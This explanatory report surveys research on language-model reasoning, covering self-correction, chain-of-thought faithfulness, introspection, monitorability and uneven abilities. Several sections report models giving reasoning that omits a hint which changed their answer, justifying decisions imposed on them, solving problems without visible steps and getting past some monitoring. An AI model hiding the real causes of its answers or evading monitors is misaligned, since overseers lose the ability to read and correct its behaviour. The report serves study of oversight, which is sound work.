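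To make the model reconsider its first attempt, the researchers added "Wait, we need to reconsider" to the prompt and ran the model again. Mathematics accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been uncertain. The second attempt corrected 50,574 of about 217,000 wrong answers and changed 23,500 of about 103,000 right answers to wrong ones, so both rates were close to 23%. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones, which suggests that the gain is weaker evidence of self-correction than it appears. At the same rates, a model that started at 70% accuracy would lose about 9 percentage points.

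Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. Across 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the reasoning models corrected themselves far more often than the ordinary ones. The researchers also had Qwen3-4B solve 250 mathematics problems eight times each. In reasoning mode, attempts that included a self-correction were 27 percentage points more accurate than attempts at the same problem that did not. These results may differ from d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's partly because the studies counted different things, since repairing a step is a smaller change than abandoning a method. The labelling may also have favoured self-correction, because the model that labelled the transcripts was given the right answer and may have been more likely to label a change a correction when the attempt succeeded.

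### Does longer reasoning do harm?

If reflection can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a model might do worse by thinking longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested this in one model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and grouped the runs by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. The pattern was similar when R1 multiplied numbers of seven to twelve digits, where moderately long chains of thought did best. It was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong with more than twelve.

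Some of R1's long chains consist of what the paper calls *rumination*, in which the model repeatedly rechecks the same thing. In one, R1 had to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table with three of them together. It soon found the right answer, 720, but then tried another method, got 240, and went back and forth. By its twentieth reconsideration, it had arrived at 480.

The paper suggests two reasons why very long chains do badly. The model may be on a wrong track and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer and then reject it. The extra reasoning causes the failure only in the second case.

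Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 379 points where it already had the right answer, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the 379 points, the model never lost the answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

They also explained that accuracy often seems to fall with length because chains that find the answer tend to stop, so the ones still running are increasingly the hard cases. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among this model's unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points over the same stretch, but the loss of successful chains lowered the average by 16.8 points. This loss also explained the falls in accuracy in five other small models. *On the Optimal Reasoning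 Length for RL-Trained Language Models* adds that a model's most common answer can keep improving with length while its average accuracy declines, because the individual runs vary more.

A long chain of thought is a sign that the answer may be wrong, but its length usually doesn't cause the error. *Thoughtology* cautions against using its results to argue against test-time compute, since a hard problem may need a long chain.

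### Asking a model to check its work

Researchers have also tested intrinsic self-correction by giving a model its finished answer and asking for a review. In early work from 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems this way, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Some of the successes others had reported relied on knowing the right answers. If a researcher uses those answers to ask for revisions only where the model is wrong, the model has no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

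In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini review their answers up to ten times, which changed their accuracy only slightly. On American licensing questions, GPT-4o rose from 87.8% to 88.8% and GPT-4o-mini from 74.8% to 76.0%. On questions about research abstracts, both fell by about two points. On Spanish specialist examinations, GPT-4o answered two fewer of the 244 questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini's score did not change. GPT-4o accepted its first answer immediately on more than 85% of the questions in each set. Both models date from 2024 and are not reasoning models, so the study is weak evidence about current ones.

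Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed solution only takes going through the formula clause by clause. The table compares this task with two others, giving changes as percentages of all the problems:

| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
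|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, expert-level questions | 15.5% | 8.5% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 10.6% | 9.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

Haiku made many corrections on both of its tasks. It could easily confirm a right answer only on the logical formulas, and on those it never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

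### Training models to reflect better

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, tried to train reflection directly in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model criticized its own solutions, and the researchers then trained it on the criticisms that led to the right answer. For two of the models they added reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring whether a reflection was true, specific and useful. A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the first stage and to 65.1% after the second.

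They also gave this model another model's solutions to the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, seven of which were right. Before the training, it corrected one wrong solution and made two right ones wrong. Afterwards, it corrected nine and made one wrong. The improvement is large, but the test was small and measured how well the model corrected another model's mistakes. Before training, the model could solve 55.6% of these problems by itself but got only 20% right after reading the other model's work, so seeing a wrong solution evidently made the problems harder for it.

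For more recent models, the best evidence comes from picture puzzles. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebuses, puzzles in which the arrangement of pictures and characters spells out a phrase. All eleven were more accurate in their final answers than in their first ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23% of its wrong first answers and changed 6% of its right ones to wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 6.5% and made 5.4% wrong, but still gained nearly five points because most of its first answers were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol changed no right answers to wrong ones, but few of its first answers were right. Its visible reasoning averaged only about 100 characters per puzzle, so it may have done most of its checking in reasoning that wasn't visible.

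These results show that models can correct some of their own errors, contrary to the earlier view. But even Qwen 3.8 Max corrected fewer than a quarter of its wrong first answers.

### Why errors survive a check, and what outside feedback adds

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) cites earlier research that identifies finding errors as the main bottleneck in correcting them. To find an error, a model must judge its answer without knowing the right one, using the same knowledge that produced it. Once the answer is known to be wrong, fixing it can be as simple as trying again, and a new answer can't make things worse.

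Some errors produce a visible contradiction that the model can respond to, such as a sum that comes out differently the second time. Misreading the question may not produce one, because every later step may agree with the misreading. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that most corrections followed a visible error, such as a failed check. Only reasoning models consistently rechecked a step when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

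A model's earlier text also makes its errors harder to correct. In the picture-puzzle study, Guo and colleagues took cases where Qwen 3.7 Plus had identified a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. When the model continued from its own reasoning, it kept the wrong answer 57% of the time. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the puzzle and the evidence of conflict, the rate fell to 25%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that nine models corrected a false claim more often when it was labelled as a tool's output than when it appeared as their own reasoning.

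Correcting an error can be harder than finding it, though. Qwen 3.7 Plus reached the right answer in only 18% of those cases even when its earlier reasoning had been removed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and corrected 29%. These are old models, and Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% on detection. Still, a model can evidently correct an answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the mistake.

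Outside feedback helps because it doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. A calculator returns the right product whatever the model predicted, a failed software test shows that the code doesn't work, and a proof checker rejects an invalid step however convincing it sounds. Outside feedback also protects right answers. With a perfect check, the model in the invented example at the start would have kept all 700 of its right answers, and the same 30 corrections would have raised its accuracy to 73% instead of 71%.

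A model that receives feedback on its errors still has to act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that tests whether the web links they cite work. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links. The smaller GPT-5-nano finished with 7.5%, because it kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Checks also miss errors they don't test for. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, and code can pass every test and still contain a bug.

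## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what drives the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reports the real causes of the model's answer. A tester could foresee many failures by reading faithful reasoning. For example, if a model rejected a loan application for a bad reason, its reasoning would include that reason. But a plausible explanation can be false, so researchers test for faithfulness by changing something and seeing how the answer changes. In one kind of experiment, they add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In the other, they edit or cut the reasoning.

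### Adding a hint

An invented question can illustrate the procedure that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used with open reasoning models. The model must choose the planet with the shortest day from (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Saturn.

1. The model answers the plain question and picks B, which is right.
2. The experimenter chooses a wrong option at random, say D, and adds a sentence stating that a Stanford professor of astronomy believes the answer is D.
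3. The model answers again. If it picks anything other than D, the experimenter sets the case aside, because the hint didn't win the model over.
4. If the model picks D, the experimenter concludes that the hint changed the answer. A second language model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the reasoning depends on the hint.

Suppose the chain reads "The professor is an expert, so I'll go with D." It counts as faithful, although the answer is wrong. If it instead reads "Saturn is a gas giant and spins very fast, so the answer is D," it counts as unfaithful, because the professor's suggestion changed the answer and the chain gives a different reason.

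Anthropic drew wide attention to this test in 2025 with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the acknowledgement rates a little, then stopped helping.

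Those figures are for models from early 2025. In March 2026 Young tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of it. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have been updated since. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend on both the model and the test, so comparisons between studies are not very informative.

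Even within Young's study, the acknowledgement rate depended on how it was measured. A method that began with a keyword search found acknowledgement in 82.6% of cases, while a judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint found it in 69.7%. For one Qwen model, the figures were 98.9% and 68.3%. A chain of reasoning can mention the professor and then argue for D on other grounds, and it is hard to say whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

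The models acknowledged hints involving social pressure least often. They acknowledged a false claim about their own previous answer in 35.5% of cases and the professor in 53.9%, compared with 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. The hints may not have caused some of the unacknowledged changes, because Young ran each plain question only once and a few answers would have changed anyway. When he moved the wrong option to first place without adding any text, 186 of about 6,000 answers shifted to it. If chance also accounted for 186 of the 650 cases with the "previous answer" hint, the true acknowledgement rate there would be about 50%, which is still low.

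By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Someone who reads only the answer therefore learns much less about what influenced it, though this need not be concealment, since a short answer doesn't have to list every influence.

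### Editing the reasoning

A hint experiment can reveal a cause that the written reasoning leaves out, but it can't show whether the steps the model did write affected its answer. To test that, other researchers alter the steps. Suppose a model has to work out how many eggs remain when someone buys two boxes of six and uses five. It writes "2 × 6 = 12" and "12 − 5 = 7". The experimenter changes the first line to "2 × 6 = 17", deletes everything after it and makes the model continue. If the model writes "17 − 5 = 12", its answer follows the altered text. It may instead point out the error and correct it, or answer 7 as if the line still said 12.

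Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran more than 21,000 such tests on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They edited only solutions that had led to a correct answer.

| Type of question | Accuracy before editing | Model follows the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The edits to the mathematics problems changed numbers, while the other edits changed claims in words, so the table alone doesn't prove that difficulty caused the different results. Jia and Mu therefore tried each kind of edit on the other kind of question. The model followed edits in words on only 6.5% of the school mathematics problems, but it followed numerical edits on 64.5% of harder, multistep arithmetic problems. The answers to easy problems therefore barely depended on the content of the written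 step.

Planted errors are an imperfect test of whether a model relies on a written step. A model that ignores an error may have redone the sum from the question, so the original step may still have mattered. Following an error doesn't prove that the model needed the step either. Among the general-knowledge subjects, Gemma followed errors most often on miscellaneous facts about the world, at 53.7%. These questions need little reasoning, and the model may have accepted a confident false statement because it lacked the correct fact.

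Editing the text can also exaggerate how much the original step mattered, since the model rereads the altered line and may follow it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured a step's effect by changing the model's hidden states instead. Qwen3-4B had to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names, writing down each name it reached. The researchers ran it again with one fact changed, saved the hidden states from where it wrote the new name, and inserted them at the same step of the original run without changing the visible text.

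In 76.9% of cases, inserting the states changed the answer to the one that the altered step implied. Editing the words on the same items did so in 88.2%, and inserting the states at random positions did so in only 11.3%. The written steps therefore affected the answer, but the text edits overstated their effect by 20 percentage points on the shortest trails and 7 on the longest.

### Cutting the reasoning short

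A third variation is to stop the model partway and ask for its answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states which option it will eventually choose. Another language model read the chain of thought so far and judged whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

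On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the interrupted model could often give the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. The rest of the chain read like deliberation, although the answer was usually already settled. On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods began near chance for R1 and improved together as the chain grew. The researchers scored the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate. R1 scored 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of its written reasoning lagged behind what the probe could detect.

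Much of this text is unnecessary. Stopping when the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on general knowledge and 30% on science, with similar accuracy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of reasoning models settled on an answer well before they stopped reasoning, often in a single step. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

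Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. "Wait" therefore seems to be a sign that the model is unsettled on that question. But within a response, the reflections didn't consistently coincide with the shifts, so they are a poor guide to when the model internally changes its answer.

### Asking a model about its internal states

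A model might describe its own processing more accurately when asked directly than it does in its written reasoning. The surest test is to put something into the network and see whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported a thought when he had injected nothing, so lucky guesses can't explain the successes. In some cases it reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it wasn't inferring the answer from its own text.

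A success rate of one in five shows that at least that model has some access, but not enough to rely on. Models can also wrongly explain how they did ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method people learn at school.

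Models also give reasons for decisions that someone else has imposed. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the hidden states towards the opposite decision, behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often argued for the new decision. A tester who asks "why did you do that?" may get a similar justification. Stated confidence is another kind of self-report, but a tester can compare it with the model's success rate.

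### Where a model needs its written steps

Defenders of written reasoning reply that these failures matter less on hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that when a task is too long for a single pass, the model has to write out its intermediate results, where a reader may see them.

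There is fairly good evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when they find a question harder. When He and colleagues erased the written reasoning of open reasoning models, accuracy on competition mathematics collapsed. On hard science questions, R1's text indicated its answer about as early as the probe did. Gemma's answers followed edits to its reasoning most often on hard reasoning problems. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) adds a test that asks the same questions in different languages. On knowledge questions, answers depended more on the written steps in languages with less available training text, where a model presumably finds the same question harder.

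This reply has limits, because a model can need its written reasoning and still not use it well. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of the model that followed trails of invented names, used its written steps less as the trails got longer. Changing the hidden states at a step redirected its answer in 68.4% of cases on trails of two facts, but in only 29.7% on trails of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found this in the weaker of the two models they tested.

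The argument also applies only to work too long for a model to do internally. Adopting a professor's answer takes no long calculation, so a model never has to write down that it did so. A chain of thought can therefore contain every intermediate result of a hard calculation and still leave out the hint that decided between two options. A wrong step in such a chain is a useful warning to a tester, but if the chain doesn't mention bias, that is weak evidence that there was none.

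In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be useful without being strictly faithful, as long as it helps an observer spot bad behaviour. In their tests at OpenAI, observers who read the chain did better than those who saw only the model's actions, and longer chains were typically more revealing.

### Reasoning without visible steps

These findings depend on which tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and that is changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster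 than the institute expected.

According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the model answers far faster. AISI also found that recent models get past some forms of monitoring more often than earlier models did.

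Astra had already caused an argument in September, when TNW (2026) quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying it was extremely concerning that the model could apparently solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company didn't intend this.

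An OpenAI study published in November helps to explain how developers could improve a model's unwritten reasoning unintentionally. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. Developers pursue both for other reasons.

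The study also measured how well models can control the content of their chains of thought when told to. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had reported that models were surprisingly bad at this and called it good news for oversight. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can improve this control. They describe both measures as imperfect proxies for how much an observer can learn from a chain, but they expect chains to become less informative as models become more capable.

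A result about an older model's chain may therefore not hold for its successor. Earlier models could solve a problem that takes a student ten minutes only if they wrote out steps, so their chains had to contain some of the work. Astra may solve the same problem internally, and its chain could then be as unnecessary as R1's was on general knowledge. Customers can't easily check this because they can't turn off Astra's thinking.

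## Comparisons across tasks: why ability is uneven

In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the news alarmed many people in the industry. Two months earlier, the best model on a test of reading analog clocks still misread one in three.

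The test, ClockBench, uses 180 clock designs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, the best model in March 2026 was GPT-5.4 High, which read 50.6% of the clocks correctly (the report's summary gives 50.1%). People read 90.1%. The mistakes also differed in size. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, gives the scores from the test's launch and from this September, when GPT-5.6 Sol Max was in the lead:

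| Date | Best model | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% | 75.8 points |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 90.1% | 39.5 points |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% | 24.0 points |

Scores can vary just as much within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. People may also find the inference work harder, so this gap isn't necessarily jaggedness.

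### The jaggedness index

The phrase "jagged frontier" became popular through a 2023 experiment with management consultants, but it remained a metaphor. In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues proposed a way to measure this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They work at Google DeepMind, and their example uses two Google models.

The first step is to put every task on the same scale. If a model scores $x_i$ on task $i$, and people score $\mu_i$ on average with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, then the model's *z-score* is

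$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Any value beyond a chosen limit, such as 3 or −3, counts as that limit, so that one extreme result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores over all $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i-\bar z\right)^2}$$

A model has an index of 0 if it is equally far above people at every task, or equally far below them at every task. The example covers the 2025 AIME, which has 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

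| Model and task | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or 1.50 after rounding. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the task where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

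Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method. The choice of tasks can reverse the trend. Suppose we add a third task on which both models do very badly, scoring −3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index rises to 2.05 and Gemini 3 Pro's to 2.19, which makes the newer model the more jagged one. There is no agreed list of tasks, but Morris and colleagues discuss basing one on human cognitive abilities, on practical skills, or on what people actually use AI for.

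The indices also depend on which people the models are compared with. The paper treats the people behind the mathematics scores as experts, since students have to qualify for the AIME, but it uses an ordinary human average for the visual puzzles. Most adults would solve few AIME problems or none. Compared with them, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26.

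A test's maximum score also limits how large a lead it can show. A perfect AIME score gives a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have extended its lead in mathematics, however much it had improved. Some of the apparent smoothing may come from that ceiling.

Unequal test conditions can also make comparisons unfair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. A model can have an ability and still fail a test because the answer format is unfamiliar, just as a child can fail because she misunderstood the wording.

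### A model that fails the easy puzzles

One explanation for jaggedness is that training data cover some tasks densely and others hardly at all. This is hard to trace in a commercial model, so Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, built a model small enough to make tracing possible. He trained it from scratch on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

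Each solution was written as a sequence of tokens. The first 16 described the starting board, each later token gave the next tile to slide, and a full stop marked the end. A conventional solving program generated a million of these sequences, each from a random starting board. A small model similar to those behind ChatGPT learned to predict the next token in them.

Bhatia tested the model on 3,000 new boards, and it solved all but two. On 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the solving program would have made. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

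Then he gave it a board one move from finished. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board already in order, where it only had to write the full stop. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This is because shuffling almost never leaves the tiles nearly in order. Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million training boards probably included none. Every training solution did pass through a nearly finished board just before it ended, and the model handled those last moves almost perfectly. In training, however, such positions came only after a long list of moves. A person would see no difference if the same position were the starting board, but it was a new situation for a model that had learned from the text alone.

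Bhatia's model managed the hard boards and failed on the easy ones, the reverse of what a human beginner would do, because easy boards happened to be rare in its training data. He could presumably have fixed this by adding nearly finished boards. The developer of a commercial model has a harder job, because there is no list of everything people might ask and how often each request came up in training.

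The toy model is tiny and learned only by imitation, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a commercial model's unevenness comes from thin coverage. A planning experiment described by Stanford HAI gives some idea. Researchers posed 360 problems of eight kinds, such as stacking blocks in a given order or routing deliveries, once in ordinary terms and once with a scrambled description that disguised each problem's structure. GPT-5 solved 205 problems in the ordinary version and 152 in the disguised one. LAMA, a conventional planning program that doesn't depend on what things are called, solved 204 both times. So familiar wording helped GPT-5, but it still solved about three-quarters as many problems without it. DeepSeek-R1 depended much more on the wording in the block-stacking problems, solving 19 of 45 in the ordinary version and 3 in the disguised one.

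More recent models still tend towards what is common. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a drawing game from September in which nine models drew 150 words and phrases and other models guessed them. Ordinary words scored between 70 and 87 out of 100, and scenes that defy common sense scored at most 34. Most guesses were wrong for a mouse chasing a cat, and no model guessed a cat cleaning up after a person. A slang term for rushing through as many sights as possible on a short trip, literally "special-forces tourism", came out as soldiers in camouflage. Since models both drew and guessed, a low score could come from either step, and the scenes may be harder for people to draw too.

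Ability can be uneven even when training coverage is good. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on a game whose boards have five slots, each with a running total. The networks had to predict what happens next, and only the first slot's total affects that. After training, a probe could read the first total from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other four only 5–10% of the time. All five totals could be worked out from the input, but the networks kept the one that their training target rewarded. Their predictions were almost perfect on average, yet on some specially built sequences they assigned about a quarter of the probability to wrong outcomes.

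### Rewards, tokens and perception

If models learn what their training target requires, the choice of target strongly affects what they become good at. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on automatic checks, which are easy to write for an equation or a computer program but hard for tactful advice. This suggests that ability will grow fastest in mathematics and programming. The record broadly fits this, including R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME, which came from this kind of training.

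There is little direct evidence that such rewards make models more jagged. Morris and colleagues suggest that the rewards may do so by pushing a model towards specific goals, but offer no measurements. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, prove a version of the claim inside a mathematical model of training. If a developer consistently devotes most of a fixed budget to a few abilities, the gains will be uneven, unless practice at one ability also improves the others. That exception matters because practice at mathematics might improve legal reasoning a great deal or not at all, and the theorem doesn't show which.

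The lack of an automatic check can't explain why models misread clocks, because a clock face has one right answer and, as Illingworth points out, developers can produce as many labelled pictures of clocks as they like. He thinks the ease of checking is why the scores rose so quickly once a benchmark drew attention to the problem.

Tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, is a popular explanation for mistakes in spelling and in counting letters. A model that receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens gets a code number for each one instead of the letters, so to count the r's it has to have learned how each token is spelled. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) says that models can still be brittle at counting and at simple changes to strings of symbols, though it relies on work from 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists tokenisation, prompt format and text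 length among the things that can affect a score. The mechanism is plausible, but a failure at counting letters isn't enough to establish it, since models also miscount other things. A better test would be to put spaces between the letters, so that each becomes its own token, and check whether the mistakes disappear.

The evidence for weak visual perception is more specific. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* describes experiments in which models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels on the dial. When the tip stopped short, accuracy collapsed, because the models had to extend the pointer's line to the labels and often extended it wrongly. The hour hand of an ordinary clock stops well short of the numerals. This would help explain why the models' errors are so large, since misjudging the hour hand by one numeral makes the reading wrong by a full hour.

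Inspecting an image more doesn't always lead to better answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models questions about scientific images, along with tools for examining them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%.

Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which researchers tried to improve clock reading by training models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar styles but not on photographs or on clocks with thin hands or distorted dials. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging which way they pointed. The report attributes the failures less to the training data than to how models combine visual cues. But training data that includes too few kinds of clock could also explain why the models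 did well on familiar clocks and badly on unfamiliar ones. Bhatia's model failed in the same way without any pictures. Poor perception and limited training data probably make each other worse, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The paper tested the reasoning models of the day on puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the smaller puzzles but none past a certain size, a failure the paper called "complete accuracy collapse".

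*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the result is contested. Alex Lawsen's rebuttal, published the same month as the study, argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers to the largest Hanoi puzzles, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also found that models could write a short program that solves the large Hanoi puzzles, which suggests that they knew the method.

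There is a further reason not to read too much into a sudden collapse. A stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. Imagine a model that gets every move right 99.9% of the time, at any size, and never corrects a slip:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
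| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

This model's accuracy drops sharply between 7 and 12 discs, even though the way it works doesn't change. Apple's finding was a good reason not to rely on a model to carry out thousands of steps by hand without error, but it was poor evidence that reasoning stops at some level of complexity. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) still lists collapse at a complexity threshold as one of the known kinds of jaggedness.

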